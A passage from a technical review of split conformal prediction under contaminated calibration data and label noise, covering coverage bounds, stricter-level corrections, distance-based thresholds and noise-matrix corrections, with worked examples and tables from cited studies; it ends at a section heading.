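The user doesn't know F2, but it cannot exceed 1, and in that worst case miscoverage is at most α/(1−ε). For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is 10.5%. If every bad score lies above the threshold instead, F2 is 0 and coverage rises to 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%. Contamination has no effect on coverage when F2 is 0.9, and it lowers coverage only when bad examples fall below the threshold more often than genuine ones do.

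In an appendix, Barber and colleagues prove a more general form of the α/(1−ε) bound for independent data. Each calibration example can have its own contaminating distribution and its own probability of being contaminated, and ε is the average of those probabilities. The user can also give less weight to examples from a doubtful source, which makes the average a weighted one, but the improvement can be small. Suppose α is 10%, 800 of 1000 examples each have a 1% chance of being contaminated, and the other 200, from a careless contractor, each have a 21% chance. The average is 5%, so miscoverage is at most 10.5%. Giving the contractor's examples no weight lowers the bound to 10.1%, a gain much smaller than the ordinary variation between calibration sets.

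### Why chance rarely hits the examples that matter

Suppose a storage fault wipes the labels of a random 5% of the calibration photographs, and an engineer fills the gaps with the model's own predictions. Almost all the filled-in labels score below the threshold, so F2 is close to 1. In a set of 1000, the fault hits about 50 photographs. Since 99 of the 1000 genuine scores were above the threshold, about five of those 50 photographs, on average, had scores above it. The other 45 were already below it, so changing their labels has no effect on the threshold. The threshold therefore moves down by about five places, and coverage falls by half a percentage point. An attacker would have chosen all 50 photographs from the 99 with scores above the threshold.

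The argument depends on the fault ignoring how hard a photograph is. Suppose instead that annotators skip some photographs because they can't tell what is in them, and the engineer fills in those labels. Let h be the share of bad examples among those whose genuine scores are above T. In a large sample, a share α of the recorded scores lies above T, and these include the genuine high scores that survived, so (1−h)(1−C) ≤ α. Miscoverage is then at most

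α / (1−h).

When contamination is random, h equals ε. If annotators skip 30% of the hardest photographs and none of the others, miscoverage can reach 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%, even though the engineer has filled in only 4.3% of all labels. So a user who knows that 4% of the labels are unreliable also needs to know whether those labels belong to the difficult cases.

### Calibrating at a stricter level

Since contamination multiplies miscoverage by at most 1/(1−ε), the user can cancel the effect by running ordinary split conformal prediction at miscoverage level α(1−ε). For a 90% target and ε = 0.05, the level is 0.095, and with 1000 calibration examples the threshold is the 906th smallest score instead of the 901st. The table compares this correction with the one needed against an attacker who chooses the examples, and its last two columns give the threshold rank that keeps coverage at 90% or above.

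| Share of bad examples | Lowest coverage, random | Lowest coverage, chosen | Rank needed, random | Rank needed, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 902 | 911 |
| 5% | 89.5% | 85.0% | 906 | 951 |
| 10% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 911 | none |
| 20% | 87.5% | 70.0% | 921 | none |
| 50% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 951 | none |

In the regression example with normally distributed errors, correcting for 5% random contamination makes the intervals about 1.5% longer on clean data, while certifying against 50 chosen changes makes them 19% longer.

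Zhang and colleagues credit the correction to Barber and colleagues and prove that no weaker correction is always enough. In their example, clean responses follow a standard normal distribution, bad responses are exactly zero, and the model always predicts zero, so every bad score is 0, the lowest possible. For any miscoverage level above α(1−ε), coverage of clean cases falls below 1−α once the calibration set is large enough.

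Underestimating ε raises miscoverage only slightly. If the user corrects for 5% contamination and the true share is 10%, miscoverage is at most 0.1 × 0.95/0.90, or 10.6%, compared with a target of 10%.

The correction keeps coverage at the target but doesn't limit the size of the prediction sets. If the bad scores are all very high, the corrected threshold has no upper limit once ε exceeds α/(1+α), which is 9.1% for a 90% target. Without the correction, the threshold loses its upper limit at 10%. The ranks in the lower rows of the table may therefore produce prediction sets that contain every label.

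### Bounds that depend on the bad scores

A user who has some idea of what the bad examples look like can say more. In *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, Clarkson, Xu and colleagues write the same relation as a difference:

C ≥ 1−α − ε·(F2 − F1),

where F1 is the chance that a clean score is at or below T, and both chances are averages over the draw of the calibration data. They then replace the unknown difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance d, the largest gap at any score between the two cumulative distribution functions. Coverage lies between 1−α−εd and 1−α+1/(n+1)+εd. If ε = 0.05 and the bad scores resemble the good ones closely enough that d = 0.04, coverage with 1000 calibration examples is between 89.8% and 90.3%.

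When the bad scores are very different, this bound is too pessimistic. With d = 1 it gives 85.0%, the same as for an attacker who picks the examples. But d measures the largest gap anywhere, while only the gap at the threshold matters. About 90% of clean scores lie below the threshold, so F2 can exceed F1 there by only about 0.1. The α/(1−ε) bound is the better one whenever d is larger than α/(1−ε), here about 0.105. (Clarkson and colleagues give the crossover as α/(1−α), which appears to be a slip but makes little difference at these values.)

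Clarkson and colleagues also ask when contamination makes the sets too large. If the bad scores are stochastically larger than the clean ones, meaning that F2 is at most F1 at every score, coverage stays at or above 1−α for any ε, and the only harm is larger sets than necessary. To guarantee coverage below 1−α, they require F2 to exceed F1 by at least 1/(ε(n+1)) at every score, which is 0.02 in the running example with 5% contamination. No two distributions meet this condition, because every cumulative distribution function is close to 0 at very low scores and close to 1 at very high ones. They conclude that small errors among the bad examples don't guarantee a loss of coverage, but this conclusion depends on requiring the gap at every score. If the gap is larger than 0.02 wherever the threshold is likely to fall, coverage does drop below the target.

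Their regression example shows both effects. The responses follow a linear model whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 for clean examples and a different value for bad ones. They fitted a linear regression to 1,000 contaminated examples, tested the intervals on 1,000 clean ones, and repeated this 100 times for each setting. With 20% contamination and a 90% target, average coverage rose from below the target to above it as the standard deviation of the bad errors increased past about 1. The values below come from the mixture formula, assuming a large sample and a perfect model.

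| Standard deviation of the bad errors | Coverage of clean cases | Interval length compared with clean calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 7% shorter |
| 1 | 90.0% | the same |
| 2 | 95.4% | 22% longer |
| 3 | 98.2% | 44% longer |
| 5 | 99.9% | 106% longer |

Bad examples that the model fits perfectly lower coverage by 2.5 points, the largest drop possible at this ε. Bad examples with large errors can double the length of the intervals or more. Data-entry errors, broken sensors and mismatched records usually produce large errors, so accidental contamination will more often make the sets too large.

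For set size, Clarkson and colleagues bound the change in the expected threshold by

ε · B · W.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the clean and bad scores, the average difference between them when both are sorted and paired. B is the highest value of the Beta density that describes how coverage varies between calibration sets, about 42 for 1000 examples and a 90% target. The bound is very loose. With 5% contamination and bad errors of standard deviation 3, W is about 1.6 and the threshold could move by about 3.4 under the bound, but it actually moves by about 0.13, from 1.64 to 1.77. Zhang and colleagues point out that B grows with the square root of n, so the bound gets worse as the user collects more data, and that W can be arbitrarily large.

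### How much longer the intervals can get

Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by asking how far the threshold can move under the worst contaminating distribution. For a large calibration sample and ε below α, the contaminated threshold lies between two quantiles of the clean scores, at the levels

(1−α−ε)/(1−ε) and (1−α)/(1−ε).

Bad examples with a score of zero produce the lower threshold, and those with any scores above the upper threshold produce the upper one. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the levels are 89.5% and 94.7%, which equal the lowest and highest coverage. With normally distributed errors, the threshold lies between 1.62 and 1.94, compared with 1.64 on clean data.

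An attacker who chooses which 5% of the calibration data to alter, instead of altering a random 5%, can shrink the intervals by 12% rather than 1.5%. Choosing barely helps to widen them, since they grow by 19% rather than 18%.

To turn levels into lengths, the paper assumes that the clean scores have a density of at least r around the threshold. If genuine scores are sparse there, a small change in level moves the threshold a long way. The shift from contamination is at most

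ε(1−α) / ((1−ε)·r).

In the normal example, r is about 0.12, so the formula's upper bound on the shift is about 0.39, while the largest possible shift is 0.29. The error from having a finite calibration set shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the shift from contamination does not shrink as n grows.

The same paper also allows for contaminated training data, which acts through the model instead of the threshold. It assumes a stable learning algorithm, one for which changing k of the N training examples changes no prediction by more than L·k/N. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the difference in interval length from the ideal clean interval is at most of the order

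η + L·(ε′ + 1/√N) + (ε + 1/√n) / ((1−ε)·r).

Here ε′ is the contaminated fraction of the training data, and η is the error the model would have after training on a finite clean sample. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, up to constants, for a simple model in which only the centre of the responses has to be learned, so ordinary split conformal prediction can't improve on this rate, at least in that setting.

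The stability assumption is the hardest to check. The paper derives L for linear quantile regression with a penalty on large coefficients. For median regression with inputs of length at most 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, L is 10, so replacing 1% of the training examples moves each prediction by at most 0.1. Deep neural networks have no such formula.

In the paper's simulations, the change in interval length grew steadily with contamination of the training data but rose sharply near 10% contamination of the calibration data. Contaminating both was worse than contaminating either one. The paper also found that the lowest density of clean scores over the range where the threshold could fall decreased as ε grew, which is why each further bad example does more harm.

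Zhang and colleagues then contaminated calibration data from four public regression datasets in more ordinary ways, by shifting the responses, increasing their variance, adding noise with occasional extreme values, or changing the inputs and the noise together. The change in interval length generally grew with the share and severity of contamination, and in several settings it rose steeply near 10% contamination. On the Abalone data, which the paper reports in most detail, these changes mostly did less harm than planting examples with a fixed score of 200. The exact worst case is therefore a safe limit, but it poorly predicts the effect of an ordinary recording fault.

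### Thresholds for every distribution within a distance

Huber contamination can make a kind of example rarer but can never remove it. Suppose someone deletes the hardest 1% of records from an archive before the user draws calibration examples. No ε below 1 describes this, because the deleted records can no longer appear. Barber and colleagues point out that the Huber share can be 1 even when two distributions are almost identical by other measures. Another approach is to assume only that the calibration distribution lies within some distance of the test distribution, and to choose a threshold that works for every distribution within that distance.

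For total variation distance, the threshold is easy to find. If the distance is at most δ, coverage can differ by at most δ between the calibration and test distributions. The user therefore aims for 1−α+δ and takes the score of rank

⌈(n+1)(1−α+δ)⌉.

Deleting the hardest 1% of records gives δ = 0.01, and the rank for 1000 examples is 911. For δ = 0.05 the rank is 951, the same one used to certify against 50 chosen changes. The ranks agree because this assumption lets the chance of corruption depend on the example. For example, someone who sees the examples one at a time and replaces 5% of them, choosing only high-scoring ones, stays within δ = 0.05.

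Other distances use the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to each kind of case. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of that ratio. The best-known one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, uses f(t) = t·log t. Barber and colleagues mention a method by Cauchois and colleagues that assumes the test distribution is within a stated f-divergence of the calibration distribution.

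The threshold follows from sorting cases into covered and missed, because merging outcomes can't increase an f-divergence. If a threshold covers a share β of the calibration distribution and a share z of the test distribution, and the divergence is at most R, then

β·f(z/β) + (1−β)·f((1−z)/(1−β)) ≤ R.

For each β, the user finds the smallest z that satisfies this condition, then picks the β whose smallest z is 1−α and runs split conformal prediction with β as the target. Because the smallest z is a convex function of β, the guarantee still holds after averaging over calibration sets.

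Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.14 apart have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01. At that divergence, a 90% target requires β = 93.7%, which makes intervals in the normal example 13% longer. The same inequality gives the bound α/(1−ε) if f is zero for ratios up to 1/(1−ε) and infinite above that. This f fits Huber contamination, which can't make any kind of case more than 1/(1−ε) times as common in the test data as in the calibration data.

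The Kullback–Leibler version needs a value for R, and it needs the calibration distribution to give some probability to everything that can happen in the test data. According to Clarkson and colleagues, the method of Cauchois and colleagues first estimates the size of the shift between calibration and test data. If the calibration labels are corrupted, any such estimate requires test cases with trustworthy labels.

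A third kind of distance combines rare large errors with small errors everywhere. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025), by Liviu Aolaritei and colleagues, allows a share δ of the probability to move anywhere and the rest to move by a limited distance. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, gives the resulting threshold. The user raises the target to 1−α+δ, as for total variation, and then adds the largest change c that the small movements can make to any score:

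threshold = score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α+δ)⌉ + c.

This method suits temperature records in which 5% of the readings are nonsense and the rest may be off by up to 0.1 degrees. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of one degree, the threshold is 1.96 + 0.1 = 2.06 degrees. With c = 0, the method is the same as the one for total variation.

The table shows the effect of each assumption in the normal example at a 90% target. The allowances are not equivalent, so the table does not rank the methods.

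| What the user assumes | Coverage to aim for | Interval length on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Random contamination of at most 5% | 90.5% | 1.5% longer |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.01 | 93.7% | 13% longer |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.05 | 95% | 19% longer |
| 5% moved anywhere, other scores changed by at most 0.1 | 95%, then add 0.1 | 25% longer |

The gap widens for stricter coverage targets. At a 99% target, a total variation allowance of 0.01 equals the entire permitted miscoverage, so the threshold becomes infinite. The correction for 1% random contamination only lowers the miscoverage level from 0.01 to 0.0099, which for 1000 calibration examples means taking the 992nd smallest score instead of the 991st.

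## Why does random label noise do less harm, and how is it corrected?

Random labelling mistakes usually push coverage above the target, but they also enlarge the prediction sets, which can grow to include half of all classes. Several methods undo this growth by estimating how much of it the mistakes caused. These methods all require knowing how noisy the labels are, and they lower coverage further if an attacker chose the mistakes.

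### How often a random label lands in the prediction set

The simplest model is uniform noise. With K classes, each calibration label is kept with probability 1−ε and otherwise replaced by a random draw from all K classes. The draw sometimes returns the true label, so the share of wrong labels is ε(K−1)/K, which is 18% for ε = 0.2 and ten classes. Some papers call this share the noise rate.

Uniform noise is Huber contamination with real inputs and random labels. A random label scores at or below the threshold exactly when it belongs to the prediction set for its input, and a set of s labels contains a random label with probability s/K. If C is the coverage of true labels and A is the average set size, then

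noisy coverage = (1−ε)·C + ε·A/K.

Noisy coverage is the chance that the set contains the recorded label, which calibration keeps at or above 1−α. Solving for C gives

C ≥ 1−α + (ε/(1−ε)) · (1−α − A/K).

Clean coverage therefore stays at or above 1−α whenever the average set holds at most (1−α)K labels. With ten classes and a 90% target, the limit is nine labels, and a model whose average set is larger than that has little practical use.

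With ten classes, ε = 0.1 and sets that average two labels, clean coverage is (0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2)/0.9, or 97.8%. About 90 labels in a calibration set of 1000 are wrong. An attacker who chose which 90 labels to change might lower coverage to 81.0% by switching them to the label the model prefers, which is almost always in the set. A random label falls in a set of two only one time in five. The other random labels count as misses, so the threshold rises until total misses are back at 10%.

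The general bound for random contamination, α/(1−ε), would allow 11.1% miscoverage here, because it has to cover bad examples that always score low.

### When the noise exceeds the permitted misses

Now take 100 classes and ε = 0.2, still with a 90% target. The sets may miss only 10% of the recorded labels, and 20% of those labels are random. Even if the sets contain every surviving label, they must also contain at least half of the random ones, and the only way to do that is to include half of the classes. The identity gives the same answer: C cannot exceed 1, so 0.9 ≤ 0.8 + 0.2·A/100, and A is at least 50. In general,

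A ≥ K(ε−α)/ε.

This lower limit on average set size appears once the noise rate ε is larger than the allowed miss rate α. With 1,000 classes and a 90% coverage target, there is no minimum at 8% noise, but at 12% noise the prediction sets must contain at least 167 labels on average. With a 99% target and only 2% noise, they must contain at least half of all classes on average.

The formula doesn't depend on model quality, so a better model cannot help. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, calibrated four image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, after replacing 20% of the labels at random. The average prediction set contained 1.5 to 3.6 labels with clean data, depending on the classifier, and 501 to 504 with noisy data. Coverage was at least 99.9%, so the guarantee held, but the sets were too large to be useful.

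### When users can ignore the noise

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, advise that "a user should feel safe deploying conformal prediction even with noisy labels". They prove that ordinary calibration keeps clean coverage at or above 1−α under four sets of conditions:

| Score | Noise | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| APS, without its random fraction | Uniform over the classes | Rank the classes in the order of their true probabilities |
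| One minus the model's probability | Uniform, with ε at most (1−1/K)² | Give the exact probabilities of the noisy labels |
| Distance outside an interval between two predicted quantiles | Symmetric, single-peaked and independent, added to a response with the same shape | Put the two quantiles on either side of the median |
| Prediction error divided by an uncertainty estimate | Makes a deviation from the mean larger than any given size at least as likely as before | Predict the mean exactly |

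In each case the noise spreads the scores out, so the threshold rises. For APS, each set holds the top-ranked classes. The j most probable of K classes have a total probability of at least j/K, so the set contains the true label at least as often as it contains a random label. Therefore A/K ≤ C and, by the identity, C ≥ 1−α.

Einbinder and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They took the majority vote as the truth and calibrated on one annotator's labels, which disagreed with it on about 5% of photographs. With 2,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage of the majority label rose to about 93%. In another experiment, they predicted the average score that about 200 people gave a photograph for its looks. Calibrating on the average score from ten randomly chosen raters produced wider intervals,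 which covered the full average more than 90% of the time.

In simulations, some kinds of label noise did lower coverage. With ten classes and 5% wrong labels, uniform noise raised coverage to around 94%, and noise that imitated a good classifier's mistakes had a similar effect. But coverage fell below 90% when the noise relabelled the rarest classes as the most common one. In regression, symmetric noise and noise that pushed responses away from their mean were harmless, while noise that pulled responses towards their mean or always pushed them upwards lowered coverage. The upward noise no longer lowered coverage when the model was trained on clean data and only the calibration set was noisy.

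The rare-class case is realistic, and Einbinder and colleagues say it happens in medicine. Suppose 50 of 1000 calibration scans show an unusual disease and a radiologist has recorded all of them as normal. The model, trained on similar records, also classifies them as normal, so these 50 examples get low scores and count as successes. If the prediction sets for such patients always omit the disease, true coverage is about 85%, and coverage among patients with the disease is zero.

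*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson et al.) gives a condition that separates this case from the harmless ones when the noise depends only on the true class. Ordinary calibration keeps its coverage if, for every class and every threshold, the true label is at least as likely as any particular wrong label to score at or below the threshold. The condition fails for patients with the unusual disease, because "normal" gets a low score more often than the correct label does.

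Einbinder and colleagues also prove that for any noise that changes the labels, some score function exists for which noisy calibration covers less than clean calibration would. They regard the damaging cases as unlikely in practice "unless facing a malicious attacker", which is the case in poisoning. Flipping one or two labels to the model's own preferred label lowers coverage when the calibration set is small, so their advice suits people who know that their label errors are accidental and have checked that the errors don't relabel rare classes as common ones. The advice also addresses only coverage, not set size. With many classes and noise above α, following it means accepting prediction sets of 500 labels.

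### Estimating clean coverage from noisy labels

If the user knows ε, the identity also works backwards. Every quantity in it except C can be measured on the noisy calibration data, so at any candidate threshold

estimated clean coverage = (F − ε·A/K) / (1−ε),

where F is the share of calibration examples whose recorded label scores at or below the threshold and A is the average size of the sets that the threshold produces on the calibration inputs. The user tries different thresholds until the estimate equals 1−α. Here is what this might look like with ten classes and ε = 0.1:

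| Threshold | Recorded labels covered | Average set size | Estimated clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 79.0% | 1.0 | 86.7% |
| 0.70 | 82.2% | 1.2 | 90.0% |
| 0.80 | 85.0% | 1.5 | 92.8% |
| 0.95 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 97.8% |

Ordinary calibration would set the threshold at 0.95, where the sets cover 90% of the recorded labels. The correction lowers it to 0.70, which shrinks the average set from 2.0 labels to 1.2. Penso calls the method noise-aware conformal prediction and shows that the corrected threshold is lower than the ordinary one exactly when the ordinary one gives sets of at most (1−α)K labels on average.

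F and A come from a finite sample, so the estimate can be too high. To guard against this, the user aims for 1−α+D instead of 1−α, with

D = ((1+ε)/(1−ε)) · √( ln(4/δ) / (2n) ).

Then with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, clean coverage lies between 1−α and 1−α+2D. The allowance D does not depend on the number of classes, but it is large for small calibration sets. With n = 1000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, D is 6.7 percentage points, so the user has to aim for 96.7% coverage to guarantee 90%. With δ = 0.001, the value in Penso's experiments, the target rises to 97.9%, about the same as the 97.8% the user would get in the example above without any correction.

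Penso found the allowance larger than needed in practice. Without it, average coverage over 1,000 random splits stayed between 89.3% and 90.1% on four image datasets, but no finite-sample guarantee applies.

### Noise that depends on the class

Uniform noise is a poor description of an annotator who often mistakes foxes for dogs and never for lorries. A noise matrix P can hold these habits: P(i, j) is the probability that the recorded label is j when the true one is i. Suppose 10% of patients are ill, and the records list 30% of ill patients as healthy and 5% of healthy patients as ill. At some threshold, the user counts what share of all calibration examples fall into each of these cells (a set with both labels counts in both rows):

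| | Recorded healthy | Recorded ill |
|---|---|---|
| Set contains "healthy" | 0.824 | 0.071 |
| Set contains "ill" | 0.108 | 0.057 |

Call this table M. Coverage of the recorded labels is the sum of its diagonal, 0.824 + 0.057, or 88.1%. Clean coverage is the sum of the diagonal of M·P⁻¹, where P⁻¹ is the inverse of the noise matrix. In this case that sum is

(1.077 × 0.824 − 0.462 × 0.071) + (1.462 × 0.057 − 0.077 × 0.108) = 0.930.

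The true coverage is 93.0%, so the user can lower the threshold. For uniform noise, the calculation reduces to the simpler formula. The calculation assumes that the recorded label depends only on the true class, so it would be wrong if the annotators' errors were mostly on blurred scans.

Clarkson and colleagues use the matrix in the other direction, as the probability of each true class given the recorded one, so they also need to know how common each class is among clean labels. From these they estimate g, the amount by which clean coverage exceeds noisy coverage at a given score. Their method, contamination-robust conformal prediction, takes the smallest rank i for which

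i/(n+1) + g ≥ 1−α + B,

with g evaluated at the i-th smallest score. The allowance B makes the usual guarantee hold, an average coverage of at least 1−α over calibration sets. For uniform noise and equally common classes it is very nearly

B = (2ε(K−1) / (K(1−ε))) · √(πK/n).

With n = 1000 and ε = 0.1, this is 3.5 points for ten classes, about half of Penso's allowance at δ = 0.01. For 100 classes it is 12.3 points. Adding that to 90% gives more than 100%, so every set has to contain every label.

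In *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, Sesia, Wang and Tong start with coverage within each class and define a "coverage inflation factor" for each one. The factor's expected value controls how far real coverage departs from the target when users ignore the noise, and it can be positive or negative. If some photographs labelled as rabbits are really of dogs, and the model gives them a low probability of being rabbits, the threshold for rabbits rises and rabbits get too much coverage. If the model gives the mislabelled photographs a higher probability of being rabbits than it gives photographs of real rabbits, the threshold falls and coverage of rabbits drops.

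According to Penso, their correction solves the same equation as the others and needs the same class frequencies as Clarkson's, but its allowance depends on the number of examples in the smallest class. With 10,000 calibration images, 100 classes and ε = 0.2, that allowance was 16.3 points, again too much for a 90% target. A "boosted" version, which needs further assumptions, uses the lower of the corrected and ordinary thresholds.

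Penso also derives an allowance for a general noise matrix, which is much larger than the one for uniform noise. With ten classes, 5,000 examples, 20% noise and δ = 0.001, it is roughly 50 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about half a million calibration examples. Without any allowance, the matrix correction did well on CIFAR-100 with two kinds of non-uniform noise. The corrected sets averaged 6.5 labels in both cases, the same as with clean labels, and coverage was 90.0%. Without correction, the sets averaged 49 and 50 labels.

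### Adjusting each score

Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, change the calibration scores and leave the rest of the procedure alone. If the recorded label is wrong with a known probability, the score of the unknown true label has an expected value, and that value replaces the recorded score:

adjusted score = (1−ε) · (score of the recorded label) + ε · (average score over all K labels).

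For a photograph with scores of 0.50 for "cat", 0.64 for "fox", 0.89 for "dog" and 0.97 for "rabbit", the average is 0.75. If the recorded label is "rabbit" and ε = 0.2, the adjusted score is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.926. If it is "cat", the adjusted score is 0.55. The user takes the threshold from the adjusted scores in the usual way and compares it with the unadjusted scores of new cases.

The method needs only ε, but it assumes that all classes are equally common and has no proof of coverage. Penso and Goldberger argue that a variant that also adjusts the scores of new cases achieves coverage if the model ranks the classes correctly, but this variant gives larger sets. With the simplest score, one minus the model's probability, the variant's sets are identical to the uncorrected ones.

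On four medical image datasets with 20% uniform noise, the APS version of the method reduced set sizes without reaching those of clean calibration:

| Dataset (classes) | Size, clean labels | Size, no correction | Size, adjusted scores | Coverage, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cells (8) | 3.47 | 5.14 | 3.87 | 92.6% |
| Colon tissue (9) | 4.27 | 6.21 | 5.16 | 93.6% |
| Skin lesions (7) | 3.95 | 5.10 | 4.37 | 92.4% |
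| Abdominal scans (11) | 4.07 | 6.67 | 5.20 | 95.2% |

Coverage stays above 90% because the method does not target 90%. Averaging moves extreme scores inwards, which lowers a high threshold, but the 90th percentile of the averaged scores differs from that of the true scores.

### Set sizes with known and unknown noise

Penso compared the classification methods on the same data, with 20% uniform label noise, a 90% coverage target and the simplest score. Every method received the true noise rate.

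| Dataset (classes) | Clean labels | No correction | Adjusted scores | Clarkson and colleagues | Sesia and colleagues | Penso, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 0.9 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 2.0 | 50.1 | 11.7 | 11.1 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 3.8 | 98.3 | 28.1 | 200 | 200 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 3.6 | 501.3 | 55.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.8 |

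The uncorrected set sizes are all close to half the number of classes, as the identity requires. The choice of method matters little with ten classes. With hundreds, only the method whose allowance does not depend on K gives sets small enough to be useful, and its coverage was between 91.9% and 93.6% on the three larger datasets. If anything, the comparison disadvantages this method, because it guarantees coverage for all but a share δ of individual calibration sets, while the other two guarantee it only on average over sets. On ImageNet, 2,500 calibration images, fewer than three per class, gave results almost as good as calibration with clean labels.

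Real annotators are harder to correct for. CIFAR-10N contains CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Clarkson and colleagues calibrated on 10,000 of these labels with the APS score:

| Labels | Share wrong | Coverage, no correction | Size | Coverage, corrected | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9% | 94.0% | 2.00 | 89.9% | 1.55 |
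| First worker | 17% | 97.3% | 3.00 | 90.2% | 1.67 |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 99.0% | 5.47 | 91.7% | 2.19 |

These results are good, but they rely on a noise matrix computed by comparing the workers' labels with the true ones, and an ordinary user doesn't have the true labels. The uncorrected figures also show that human mistakes differ from random ones, since people and models tend to confuse the same animals. With prediction sets of two labels, uniform noise would have raised coverage in the first row to about 97.8%. Coverage reached only 94.0%, which suggests that about half of the workers' wrong labels were inside the prediction sets, compared with one in five for random labels.

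In the same paper's simulations, where the noise was uniform, corrected coverage was 91.5% to 91.7%, about equal to the target plus the allowance. On the real labels, with error rates of 9% and 17%, it was near 90%, although the allowance should have added a point or two there as well. Labeling mistakes that depend on the photograph, and not only on its class, would explain the shortfall.

### Numerical labels

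In regression, label noise shifts the response by some amount instead of assigning the wrong class. Suppose a model's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the calibration responses contain independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. The recorded errors then have standard deviation √1.25, so the threshold for a 90% target is 1.84 instead of 1.64, and coverage of clean responses is 93.4%. A user who knows both distributions can divide the threshold by √1.25 to recover the clean threshold.

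*Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise* (Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer, 2025) extends the noise-matrix method to numerical labels. For each possible response ℓ, the method uses the probability that the interval contains ℓ and the label takes the value y. Label noise blurs this function of y by convolving it with the noise distribution. The user measures the blurred function on the noisy calibration data, reverses the convolution numerically, and adds up the values where ℓ and y coincide to estimate the clean coverage. The algorithm starts from the ordinary threshold and lowers it in steps of 0.05 until the estimate drops below 1−α, then goes back one step.

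The algorithm cuts the range of responses into narrow bins and solves a least-squares problem at every step. It has no finite-sample guarantee. It must be given the shape and size of the noise, and the noise must be independent of the input once the true response is known. Cohen and colleagues tested it on predicting a person's age from a chest X-ray and a child's bone age from a hand scan. They added normal noise to the calibration labels with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where the ages have a standard deviation of 1, and gave the algorithm three different noise levels.

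| Calibration | Threshold, chest | Coverage, chest | Threshold, hand | Coverage, hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 2.48 | 90.0% | 2.40 | 90.1% |
| Noisy labels, no correction | 3.73 | 96.1% | 3.31 | 94.1% |
| Corrected, assuming 0.15 | 2.71 | 91.5% | 2.44 | 90.8% |
| Corrected, assuming 0.20 (true) | 2.53 | 90.6% | 2.42 | 90.1% |
| Corrected, assuming 0.25 | 2.36 | 88.5% | 2.37 | 89.7% |

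Interval length in this set-up is proportional to the threshold. The thresholds therefore imply that correcting with the true noise level gives intervals within 2% of the length from clean calibration, while uncorrected intervals are 50% longer for chest X-rays and 38% longer for hand scans. The paper's reported interval lengths don't follow this proportion. For hand scans, a 3% lower threshold goes with 24% shorter intervals, which can't happen with one model, so the thresholds and coverage are safer figures to use.

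When the training labels are noisy too, the paper estimates the noise level from a network that also predicts its own variance. On very easy images, that variance should be almost entirely label noise, so the paper uses the average of the lowest 1% of predicted variances as its estimate. On chest X-rays with true noise levels of 0.2 and 0.3, the estimates were 0.205 and 0.314, and coverage after correction was 90.0% and 90.5%. The method depends on having some images whose true labels the network can predict almost perfectly.

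### What a wrong noise rate does

Assuming too little noise leaves some of the excess coverage in place and is harmless. Assuming too much lowers the threshold below the correct one. For uniform noise, a user who corrects for ε′ when the true rate is ε gets

C = 1−α + (ε−ε′)·(1−α − A/K) / (1−ε),

with A the average set size at the chosen threshold. In the ten-class example the true rate is 10%. Correcting for 5% gives clean coverage of about 94%, correcting for 15% gives 85.5%, and correcting for 20% gives 81%. Each percentage point of overestimated noise costs almost a percentage point of coverage.

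A generous ε is unsafe here, whereas it is the safe choice in the correction for Huber contamination of unknown form. Clarkson and colleagues note that their allowance B grows with ε, so an upper limit on the noise can serve as a worst case. That is true for B, but the estimate g also grows with ε, and a larger g lowers the threshold. A user who knows only a range for the noise should use the upper end in the allowance and the lower end in the correction.

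If a recheck of 200 labels finds 20 mistakes, the true share of wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. Some training methods for noisy data estimate the noise during training. Penso and Goldberger combined one of these methods with their adjusted scores on the skin-lesion images, and set sizes and coverage were much closer to those of clean calibration than without correction. Estimating the noise this way is less reliable when some classes are rare. In related work on adjusting a model's probabilities, Penso found that correction with an estimated noise matrix failed on a chest X-ray dataset that consisted largely of scans with no finding, but worked once he removed that class.

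A correction can assume the wrong pattern of noise as well as the wrong rate. On CIFAR-10N, Penso treated the workers' labeling mistakes as uniform and used the published error rates. For the majority labels with the APS score, coverage fell from 91.7% without correction to 88.5% with it, because the correction assumed that wrong labels seldom fall inside the prediction sets, and the workers' wrong labels often did. Coverage stayed between 90.4% and 94.5% in the seven other combinations of labels and score.

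Cleaning the data can cause the same failure. Suppose a hospital has measured 10% uniform label noise in its records, and a colleague then corrects every label without telling the person who runs the calibration. The calibration still adjusts for the 10% noise, so coverage drops to about 82%.

The noise rate is known exactly in one application, local differential privacy, where people randomise their own answers before sending them in so that the recipient can't be sure of anyone's true label. In the version Penso uses, a random label replaces the true one with probability K/(K−1+eᵖ), where p sets the strength of privacy. For ten classes and p = 4 that is 15.7%, and the noise is uniform by design.

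### Why the corrections fail against an attacker

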